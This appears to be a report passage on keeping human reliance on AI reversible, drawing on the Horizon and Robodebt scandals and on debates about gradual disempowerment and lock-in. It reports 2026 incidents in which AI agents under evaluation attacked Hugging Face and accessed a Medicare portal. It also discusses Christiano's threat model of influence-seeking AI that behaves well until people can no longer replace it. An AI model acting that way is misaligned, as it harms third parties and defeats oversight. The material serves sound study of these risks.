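Deferring to an AI system can also make a group's decisions worse even when it improves each member's. Suppose 101 residents vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60% chance of getting it right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time, an example of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If they all copy an AI system that is right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time. Real voters influence one another, so they would fall short of 98%, and a system that was right 99% of the time would do better than even the independent voters.

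Dissent is useful even when the dissenters are wrong. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never have to defend a true opinion tend to forget the reasons for it. Cities that ignore a good system's advice also provide the comparison that shows the system is good, although their residents face a higher risk of death.

### Deference that people can take back

These replies allow people to defer, but give them a reason to keep the power to stop. Many governments, for example, let an independent central bank set interest rates. The legislature can still change the law that gives the bank this power, and outside economists can tell legislators when they think the bank is doing badly.

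The argument for deference supports only deference that people can revoke. If people should defer because the system judges better, they should stop when it no longer does. Keeping the power to stop carries a risk, because voters might abandon a life-saving system after one shocking accident. The council could reduce this risk by requiring two votes a few months apart. If it gave up the power, a mistake could continue for as long as the system ran.

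The council also needs the practical means to use its power. If the city has dismissed its traffic engineers and kept no records of its own, the council can vote to stop using the system, but it will have nobody who can set the traffic lights the next day.

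## Why do institutions fail to correct a computer's mistakes?

Before a council can vote to stop using a faulty traffic system, somebody has to notice the fault and enough councillors have to believe them. Some institutions have got stuck at these steps for years, even with software much simpler than a language model.

### Getting rid of bad policies

The philosopher Karl Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, argued that political philosophers should ask how people can get rid of bad rulers "without bloodshed, without violence". Since Plato, they had asked who should rule. Any ruler can be wrong, including a majority of voters, so a country needs a way to limit the damage. Popper favoured a constitution that lets a majority dismiss the government. His reason was that nobody has yet invented a better procedure, and he didn't claim that such votes are usually right.

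The physicist David Deutsch extends this idea to policies and to knowledge in general. Thousand Nations' *Part of every bad political doctrine in history* (2011) reproduces a passage in which he judges systems of government by how well they remove bad leaders and policies, not by how well they pick good ones. In *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (Nautilus, 2013), he says that a patient who doubts a treatment should ask whether anybody has tried hard enough to find errors in the idea behind it, rather than whether she or the doctor is more likely to be right.

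The duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes matters because a society that keeps those means can still repair its other mistakes. Quotewise quotes Deutsch wondering whether this duty is the only moral imperative, but a cruel act can be wrong even if it leaves every court and newspaper intact.

Elections are poorly suited to correcting a computer's mistakes. They come every few years and settle hundreds of questions at once, while officials choose and run most government software. Popper himself remarked that civil servants are difficult, if not impossible, to hold accountable. Samuel Kuypers proposes judging political systems by all the harm involved in replacing bad decision-makers, which would include delay and waste as well as violence.

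### Easy to change or easy to judge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, many other things depend on it, so correcting it tends to be more expensive. He called this the dilemma of control. Croy (1996) recounts his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution.

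Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and undo it before it does much damage. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he therefore distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He also warned that people with a stake in an established technology can avoid criticism of it when scrutiny is light or the reviewers aren't independent. Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected this warning.

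Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose that running an old accounting system alongside a new one costs £2 million a year and would save £20 million if the new one developed a serious fault. This is worth paying for if the chance of such a fault is above 10% a year. But if prediction really is hopeless, nobody can estimate that chance. Croy concludes that people can usually predict to some degree, and that they should always develop some easily corrected options without insisting that every technology be easy to correct.

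This is a fair criticism, but some precautions cost so little that an organisation can justify them without a good estimate. For example, it can decide not to prosecute anyone based solely on a new computer's output, which doesn't require keeping a second computer.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but worried that this might take them far longer than the machine takes to act. Their criticism could then be useless "until long after it is relevant". In one of his examples, the owner of an automated bottle factory goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production.

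Wiener pointed out that people who have the power to stop a machine also need to know when to stop it. He compared operators who lack this knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who fall over because they can't sense their body's position. The factory owner could have switched off the machines on any day of those six months, but he didn't know he needed to.

### Four steps to a correction

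Noticing a mistake is only the first step in correcting it. Whoever notices it has to be believed, and the news must reach somebody with the authority to stop the system. The organisation also needs something to fall back on, such as an older method, or it may carry on with a system it knows is faulty. Each step has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up, and detecting a fault within a minute helps little if it then takes ten years to convince the employer.

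Official inquiries have examined two government computer systems in enough detail to show where correction failed.

### Horizon

Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing, but some of these shortfalls existed only because of software errors.

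Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). More than 10,000 people are seeking redress (Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*). Many of them lost money or their branch without facing a court. The public inquiry heard that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, ten of whom had attempted it, and found that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal (BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*).

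Sub-postmasters noticed the problem almost immediately, because the cash in their tills didn't match the figure on the screen. But they struggled to get anyone to believe them. Many have testified that staff on the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having this problem.

The Post Office could also have noticed from its own statistics that something might be wrong. Mayer Brown reports only 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, most of them after the first use of Horizon in 1996. That is about eight a year, compared with more than 56 a year afterwards. People who couldn't read computer code could still have asked why convictions had risen sevenfold. A better accounting system might have caught thieves whom paper ledgers had missed, but the Post Office could have tested that explanation by checking whether the accused had any of the missing money.

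In Volume 1 of the inquiry's report, published in July 2025 and mainly about the victims and their compensation, Williams found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", as quoted in Newsio's *At least 13 people may have taken their own lives* (2025). Williams was also satisfied that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that the later version, Horizon Online, had faults. The inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes what executives knew, and when, as a separate theme, and in July 2026 the inquiry's home page was still leading with Volume 1.

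In July 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office did not tell the people it had already helped to convict, whose lawyers first saw the advice in 2020.

Sub-postmasters eventually forced the correction themselves. A group of 555, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In January 2024 a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and on 24 May Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest.

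Correction therefore took 16 years counting to the last convictions, or 25 counting to the Act, and some postmasters died before it was complete. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes a passage of the report saying that a significant percentage of those who died after the inquiry began had not received the full redress they were owed.

Replacing Horizon in thousands of branches would have been slow and expensive, as Collingridge would have expected. But the Post Office could have stopped the worst harm while still using Horizon for its accounts, by no longer prosecuting people on Horizon evidence alone.

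### The presumption that computers work

English law made sub-postmasters even less likely to be believed. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who used computer evidence in court to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section with effect from 2000 (Law Society Gazette, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

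According to EWI, a body for expert witnesses, a defendant can challenge the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The side relying on the software must then prove that it wasn't. However, a sub-postmaster could see only her own branch's figures. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of errors at other branches, and she needed those records to justify asking for them.

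The presumption also encourages a mistake about probability. A computer that wrongly shows a serious shortfall once in every 10,000 balances is right 99.99% of the time, so most people would say that it works properly. But if 12,000 branches use it to balance their accounts every week, it produces about 62 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 62, a sub-postmaster with a shortfall is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

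Some version of the rule may be worth keeping. Courts handle a lot of routine computer evidence, such as phone records, and the ministry noted that making prosecutors prove every device was working could slow cases down. It consulted on reform from 21 January to 15 April 2025, and wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records. BCS, the professional body for computing, replied that the rule was "increasingly unfit" (Computer Weekly).

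The presumption that had helped to convict sub-postmasters was apparently still in force in September 2026, nearly seven years after the High Court's ruling. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described it as current law after the inquiry's report came out in July 2025. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence was listed in September 2026 as closed, with no published outcome, and the government that issued it had left office.

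### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpayments from people who had claimed welfare benefits. It compared the income they had reported with their tax records. Those records showed what somebody had earned in a year but not when, so the scheme spread the total evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, a method called income averaging.

A hypothetical example shows why averaging fails. A claimant earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and receives a demand for money she doesn't owe. She may need old payslips to disprove it, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

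The Department of Human Services set out the main features of the scheme in a June 2014 minute that mentioned no legal barrier, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. That November, the Department of Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found no evidence that anyone passed this advice on to Human Services at the time. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure in 2015 and started a pilot that year.

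Public criticism of Robodebt was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government carried on with it until November 2019 (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)). That month, the Federal Court found that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The scheme ended in 2020, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Prime Minister's statement on the final report refers to more than 500,000 victims, perhaps because that figure includes people who received a demand but never paid.

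In the same statement, the ministers' political opponents accuse them of ignoring warnings for almost five years. Those opponents had promised the inquiry during an election campaign, but the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, was similarly critical. In a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she describes how little interest anyone took in whether the scheme was legal, and then "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis.

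Collingridge's dilemma doesn't fit this case well, because the government's own lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme harmed anyone, when dropping it would have cost almost nothing. The lawyers had completed the first step of correction before the correction time began.

The later steps failed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but each ruling cancelled only the debt in front of them. The tribunal didn't publish these rulings, and the department didn't appeal them, though an appeal would have taken the question to a more public forum. Officials could have gone back to checking claims individually, as they had before. But ending the use of averaging meant giving up savings the government had counted on and repaying what it had already collected.

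Mistakes like this can become entrenched even when the technology is easy to change, because admitting them becomes more expensive over time. Every debt the scheme collected increased the amount that would be owed if the error were admitted, and so did every conviction of a sub-postmaster. An institution that waits until it is certain of a mistake may no longer be able to afford to admit it.

Elections solved neither problem. Britain changed its governing party in 2010, but convictions based on Horizon continued. Australian voters re-elected the same government in May 2019, more than two years after Robodebt became notorious. In both countries, the decisive step was a court case brought by people the system had harmed.

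When organisations share responsibility, each can avoid it, which is why Popper disliked coalition governments. Fujitsu wrote the software that the Post Office relied on in court, and ministers owned the Post Office but left it to run itself. In Australia, one department had the legal advice and another ran the scheme.

### The 2026 incidents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI traced it to its own agents and moved to contain them. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it.

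In June, OpenAI's agents had also accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but the government did not hear about this until 10 September. Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had paused training its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed government sites. Press Trust of India, however, linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September.

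| Case | First harm or access | Later event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | Last convictions, 2015 | 16 years |
| Horizon | 1999 | Act quashing convictions, May 2024 | 25 years |
| Robodebt | 2015 | Government stops relying on averaging alone, November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | OpenAI traces the attack, 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | June 2026 | Government learns of the access, 10 September | 72 to 101 days |

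The last two rows don't measure quite the same thing as the others. The attack on Hugging Face was over a week before OpenAI identified its agents as the cause. The Medicare dates show how long it took before the government could respond, but not whether OpenAI was slow to notice the problem or slow to report it.

Nine days is much shorter than 16 years, but OpenAI had advantages over the Post Office. The victim was a technology company with its own security staff, so people took its complaint seriously. OpenAI also had the authority to stop its agents, and since this was an evaluation, no hospital or tax office was depending on them. A company would find it harder to switch off agents its customers used every day.

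OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any point during the attack, but it didn't know that it should. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia. People needed longer to investigate than the agents had taken to act.

The harm from a computer's mistake depends on how quickly it affects people as well as how long it takes to correct. In the Horizon case, courts convicted an average of about one sub-postmaster a week. Robodebt wrongly took money from 381,000 people. Even spread over five full years, that is nearly 1,500 people a week, which is more than all the Horizon convictions. A conviction is usually much worse than a false debt, so the totals aren't equivalent. But if a new system makes mistakes 100 times as fast as the old one, people must correct it 100 times as fast to keep the number of victims the same.

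### Opacity or institutional interest?

An institution might fail to correct a computer's mistake because nobody can see it, or because the people who can see it are unwilling to report it. Robodebt is a clear example of the second. Income averaging is easy to understand, since it just divides a year's income by 26 fortnights, and lawyers rejected it before the scheme started.

Horizon was opaque to sub-postmasters, who couldn't inspect its code or records. Fujitsu could see much more of how it worked and kept a log of known errors. The sub-postmasters' expert used that log as evidence in the 2019 case, after the Post Office had resisted disclosing it. Most of the opacity therefore came from secrecy, and it ended when a court ordered the Post Office to let outsiders look.

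These cases suggest that institutional self-interest was the main obstacle, but they may make it look more important than it is. Governments set up inquiries into mistakes that somebody has exposed, often with documents that show who knew. If a system is so opaque that nobody ever traces its mistakes, there is no inquiry. We can't tell from two famous cases how many such mistakes there have been.

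The two obstacles can reinforce each other. Some managers at the Post Office may have sincerely believed that Horizon was reliable, and they could keep believing it because checking was difficult and would have been bad for the business. A machine-learning system could make such a belief easier to keep, because its developers may be unable to trace a particular error to a fault, as Fujitsu's engineers sometimes could. A court could order the company to hand over everything it had and still not find out why the system had accused a particular person.

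The Hugging Face attack suggests that access to records would help only partly. METR investigated it independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It was less certain why, and said only what their main motive seemed to have been. Records of what an AI system did may be enough to stop it and compensate its victims, but preventing the next failure may require knowing why the system acted as it did.

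## Could the loss of human influence become permanent?

The sub-postmasters and the victims of Robodebt eventually won because courts and parliaments could still force a powerful institution to change. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose their influence over institutions to AI and be unable to regain it. This would happen through many separate decisions to give work to machines that do it better or more cheaply, even if nobody seized power and no AI system plotted against anyone.

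### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly produce things people want. They don't claim that these systems are just, or that they serve people automatically. People influence them partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people. A government that wants to crush a protest has to find soldiers who will shoot, and a government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because no large society has ever been without it.

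AI could remove institutions' need for people. A firm that runs on AI doesn't have to attract workers, and a state funded by taxes on such firms can neglect everyone else. People would also have less influence as consumers and voters, since those without wages have little to spend and voters may not understand laws that AI systems drafted. Some institutions already profit from harming people, for example by keeping them hooked on an app, and AI may help them do it more effectively.

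People who lose influence in one system can usually defend themselves through another. Workers with little bargaining power can vote for a minimum wage, and voters whom politicians ignore can start a newspaper. But companies with few human workers could use their wealth to lobby for laws that make them richer, and AI-made news and entertainment might persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is natural. If people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state together, they have no other system through which to defend themselves.

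Oil-rich states offer a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue and need their citizens' work less. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tended to go with less democratic government. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found no sign that oil made governments more authoritarian. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. But even the richest oil state still needs human police officers and clerks, so these cases don't show what happens when a government needs almost no human workers.

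### Poorer, or only less powerful?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of power shrinks although they may live very well. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

People could grow much richer while losing most of their share of the world's wealth. Suppose, as an invented example, that people own 99% of the wealth and it grows by 5% a year, while the other 1% belongs to companies that AI systems run for themselves and grows by 15%. After 50 years, people would be more than 11 times as rich as before but would own only 51% of the total. After 100 years, they would be about 130 times as rich and own roughly 1%. People might not notice a problem until the companies could outbid them for something they needed, such as farmland.

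Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become "effectively irreversible", meaning that people would have no practical way to undo it, even if some sequence of events could. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly counts disempowerment as permanent only if people will never have a realistic means of restoring their influence. By this definition, a society that has handed over nearly everything but could take it back within ten years is dependent but not permanently disempowered.

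On the podcast AXRP (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to stop relying on AI. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the system could stop them, since most of the "people" active in the world by then would be AI systems that didn't want the change. A society with only the first problem could train people to do the work, given enough time. It would need a different remedy if other people or AI systems were trying to prevent that training.

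### Other accounts of a slow failure

Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He pointed out that machine learning makes it easier to achieve whatever people can measure, which is often only a proxy for what they want. A police force using AI to reduce reported crime might start by preventing burglaries and end up discouraging victims from reporting them. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems become more complex, this becomes too hard for people, so they automate it, and the automated version is also optimised for something measurable.

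Another reason people might not notice the decline is that they would judge how things were going by crime rates, incomes and surveys, the figures the systems have learned to improve. Christiano thinks people may never all agree that something has gone wrong, especially since they really would be getting richer for a time.

The second part of his essay describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence but behave well while people can still replace them. They would have less reason to keep cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to assume that AI systems seek influence, because in their account ordinary competition is enough to erode human influence.

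In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika used "enfeeblement" to describe people delegating so many important functions that their know-how erodes and they can no longer govern themselves. An enfeebled parliament could have full legal authority to take back the running of the power grid and face no opposition, yet find nobody who knew how to run it. The experiments on deskilling give this idea some support, but they cover single skills over minutes or months, not the abilities of a whole civilisation.

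In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh asks whether an existential catastrophe has to be a single event. She quotes Toby Ord's view that a true one must be "the decisive moment of human history". She calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. In her main scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights weaken society until it collapses. But in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, nothing has to collapse. The economy could keep growing and the courts could keep sitting, but no longer for people's benefit.

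### Why lock-in is worse than error

A society is locked in when later people cannot change its state even if they want to. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term in a milder sense, for choices that are merely hard to reverse, such as the width of railway tracks. Parliament settled on a standard gauge in 1846, and the Great Western Railway took until 1892 to finish converting its wider tracks. The conversion was expensive but possible, and engineers had decades to compare the two gauges.

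After an ordinary mistake, people can still find out that they were wrong. If Europe's rulers in 1700 had made their moral views permanent, slavery would still be legal, and its defenders would probably still think they were right. People who lock in their values cannot know which of those values their descendants would have rejected, so they should be wary of locking in even the ones they feel sure about.

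In the past, even the most rigid governments changed eventually, if only because rulers died and their successors had other ideas. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove this source of change. An institution run by AI systems could store an exact copy of its goals, check itself against that copy and correct any drift, perhaps for millions of years. Nobody has built such an institution, and today's models don't hold their goals that reliably. Even so, lock-in could be a bigger danger with AI than it was under human rulers.

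Ord describes roughly the opposite in *The Precipice* (2020). He suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and similar disasters, then spend as long as it needs working out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible steps until it has. He calls this period the long reflection. Not everybody would have to become a philosopher, and ordinary life could go on.

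The economist Robin Hanson objects that the long reflection would require somebody to stop impatient people from acting before it was over, and that a world government strong enough to do this might never give up the power. This is a serious problem with making the long reflection a formal institution. As an ideal, it still offers a useful way to test a decision, by asking whether people could reverse it if they later changed their minds.

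AI systems might be able to predict where such a reflection would end up, which would save a lot of time. But Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a simulated answer could miss much of the value if it matters that actual people do the reflecting.

### When AI systems build their successors

A mistake would be especially hard for people to undo if AI systems both designed and checked the next AI systems. This is no longer purely hypothetical, since by Anthropic's own measure its models already lead about a quarter of its AI research.

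Suppose each generation of AI has a 2% chance of passing on a fault that prevents later generations from noticing it. After 30 generations, the chance that this has happened at least once is about 45%. If independent human inspectors catch four in five of these faults before release, the chance falls to about 11%. The inspectors need some way of finding faults that the AI cannot find in itself, but they don't need to outperform it at everything.

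In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says the most likely dangerous scenarios involve a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. His 2019 essay argued that any "immune system" against influence-seeking AI depends on knowing more than the systems it watches. If AI systems know more than people, people have to automate the immune system, which may then start seeking influence itself.

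Davidson thinks the process could also go the other way. Millions of AIs working much faster than people might spend years on alignment research. If the first generation were good enough to make some progress, it would build a better-aligned second generation, which would make more progress. On this view, slight misalignment is unstable, because the AI would soon become much better aligned or turn out to be much worse.

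The outcome depends on whether anyone can tell real progress on alignment from work that only looks like progress. If people reward the AI researchers for results that look convincing, the loop could produce systems better at convincing people. Davidson accepts that alignment might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and take on more complex work, in which case even millions of researchers might not keep up.

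### Would owners and voters keep their power?

Davidson's essay is the most detailed published criticism of the argument, though he describes it as rough notes from a couple of days' work. His main objection is that people would still own capital. If nobody earned a wage, all income would go to those owners, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. He sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own property themselves, because a person can compete just as well by letting an AI make as much money as it can and keeping the profits.

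This is a strong objection to the example of companies that AI systems run for themselves, since somebody would have to let such companies exist. But it reassures only people who have capital. Davidson agrees that power could become extremely concentrated, and thinks this is far more likely than everyone losing it. The two outcomes might feel much the same to most people.

In the comments on the essay, Kulveit answered that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another commenter, replying on his behalf, added that people without wages would depend on the state more than before, because someone who loses her savings today can still work. Kulveit also argued that institutions can collect money in a person's name while giving that person no say over it. His example was His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. English kings once controlled how customs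 revenue was spent, but King Charles does not.

One reader objected that the kings didn't lose their power quietly, and that people would certainly notice if AI took power in the same way. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was then executed, and James II lost his throne. The history seems to support both the objection and the original comparison. Kings lost their power in open conflicts, but they have kept their titles for more than three centuries, which shows how long formal authority can outlast real power.

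Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about culture. Davidson thinks that people with money would decide which books, films and ideas succeed, even if AI systems made them all. Davidson also thinks that people manipulated by AI would visibly do badly, so others would not copy them. Kulveit replied that consumers don't choose their preferences independently, because culture largely forms them. Davidson's argument works best for harms that show quickly, such as addiction. A belief that makes people comfortable but slowly reduces their influence would not make them look like failures.

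If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people have done fairly well without much control over their institutions because the institutions depended on them, so past experience is a poor guide to what happens when that dependence ends. This would answer a sceptic who objects that most people have never controlled the institutions they live under. No voter can change a tax law alone, even prime ministers complain about how little they can do, and Christiano concedes that the early stages of losing influence would look much like corporate lobbying.

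### Would AI warn people in time?

If AI systems did what their users wanted, they could tell a president or a chief executive that she was about to lose control. Davidson finds it hard to see why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would then continue on the same course. He also thinks a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help, so most of the work on it can wait.

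Whether the loss of human influence becomes permanent depends partly on whom the AI serves. In his comments, Kulveit argues that a government's AI systems will probably serve the government as an institution. Officials would then approve decisions that no person had really made. If the systems served the president personally, she would have something close to a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist.

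People may also not want the warning. When Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view, he imagined AI companies dropping truthful products because customers prefer ones that flatter them and their political side. People who still used truthful AI would warn everyone else, who would take the warning as an attack. This isn't far-fetched, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. Davidson doubts that companies would go so far, because their AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and their own staff would want truthful versions. He came to think the danger was coherent but unlikely. He guesses that everybody losing power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

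Slow change is not much protection either, if the past is a guide. Robodebt ran for more than four years, even though government lawyers had identified the fault in it before it started. The Post Office's victims complained for two decades. In both cases the victims could see the harm, but the people in charge had reasons not to act.

### Resistance and agreement

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh, for describing societies that slide towards disaster without resisting. In their scenarios, he says, every feedback loop makes things worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. A global, permanent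 loss of influence would have to happen in all of them.

His point about divergence is more convincing. If a single large country kept its people in charge and did well, others could see that it was possible and copy it. But that country might not be able to keep up. Christiano thinks states that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

The history of resistance is less encouraging than Jedlička suggests. He admits that the Luddites had little lasting effect. He also mentions Hollywood's writers, who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. But the writers won because the studios still needed them, and AI could take away that leverage. People who want to resist would therefore do better to act while employers still need their work.

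Countries and companies might also agree not to compete in ways that would make them all lose control. Davidson thinks this should be fairly easy, since there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose two countries choose each year whether to race ahead with AI or hold back. Each gains 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing.

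In any single year, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if cheating ends the agreement for good, holding back is worthwhile as long as a country values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If cheating takes three years to detect, the country must value next year's gains at least 79% or so as much as this year's. And if one successful burst of racing gives a country a permanent lead, the other can never punish it, and the agreement may not hold.

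Detection could be difficult. Davidson himself describes how two countries might fail to verify each other's AI. Each country's AI would need to inspect the other's training data and code, but neither country would allow this unless it already trusted the inspecting AI not to pass on what it learned.

### Attempts to measure the process

Researchers have started to model parts of the argument, but nobody has yet measured how much influence people as a whole are losing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents a flow chart in which capable AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a longer chain in which public outrage makes human debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more to AI. Officials then lose the ability to do the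 work and so cannot challenge the AI, and the arrangement becomes permanent. Each step is plausible, but if each of five steps has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chain has only a 33% chance of reaching the end.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines disempowerment mathematically for one person who relies on an AI adviser. Her disempowerment is how well she could have done alone, judged by her original goals, minus how well she can expect to do with the adviser. If she could have scored 70 points alone and can expect 60 with advice, her disempowerment is 10. If good advice raises her expected score to 85, her disempowerment is −15.

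The model also tracks the result she could still get by her own choices if she ignored the advice. Under certain assumptions, this fallback gets worse as the adviser's influence grows, even though her goals stay the same. She might score 85 points, her best result yet, while her fallback drops from 70 to 40. For lock-in, the fallback is the more important number. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes her goals, which would be harder to detect because she would be content with the result.

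*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it permanently. A society would need to know both. Researchers could estimate people's current influence from surveys and records of who makes decisions. The likelihood of permanent loss is a forecast about something that has never happened, and experts could reasonably give very different answers.

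Sharma and colleagues suggest how the small distortions they found in conversations with Claude could have larger effects. Before people compete with AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive, but their members increasingly act on values that aren't their own, a growing share of important work will reflect those values. This is still a hypothesis, because their data cover conversations rather than firms.

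Researchers could test whether the loss of human influence becomes permanent by following the same organisations for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends such long-term studies for armed forces, along with methods like those used to forecast trends, but adds that researchers first need a formal definition of what they are looking for. A ministry could begin by counting how often its staff reject an AI system's recommendation and how often the rejection changes what happens.

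### The risk of relying too little

People could also lose their future by refusing AI's help. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe alongside extinction. A civilisation that banned advanced AI for ever might never learn to stop an engineered pandemic, and if it enforced the ban well enough, it would also be unable to reverse its choice.

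As an invented example, suppose that a civilisation without advanced AI has a 0.2% chance each year of a disaster it cannot recover from, that AI would halve this, and that handing over control carries a one-off 5% risk of permanent disempowerment. After about 51 years, a civilisation that handed over control would be more likely to have escaped both dangers than one that never did.

That is an argument against refusing for ever, but not against waiting. A ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk from other disasters, but if research in that time reduced the one-off risk of the handover from 5% to 2%, it would remove 3. Waiting would be a mistake only if the research achieved little or the other dangers were much more urgent.

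The comparison also assumes that people must give up control to get the benefits, but often they don't have to. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures without letting it run their laboratories, and they can test those predictions by experiment. A city can use AI to design a flood barrier and still decide for itself whether to build it. Keeping control is harder when people have no time to decide, such as when a cyberattack spreads in seconds. Even then, people could let the AI act at once and keep the power to review its actions and switch it off afterwards.

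## What would keep reliance reversible?

The power to switch an AI system off is of little use to people who can't manage without it. Kaminov proposes testing whether an organisation, an industry or a state could carry on its essential functions if its best AI systems were unavailable for a week, a month or a year. The work can be slower and less efficient, as long as it stays safe and people can still explain what they are doing. The result may differ between the three periods, because an organisation can get through a week by postponing things but may have to train people to get through a year.

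### A hospital without its AI

Kaminov mentions that a hospital might keep its equipment but lack staff who are used to making complex decisions without AI. In an example invented for this report, a hospital takes 300 scans a day, 60 of them urgent. Each of its five radiologists can get through 60 scans a day when an AI system drafts the reports, but only 30 without it.

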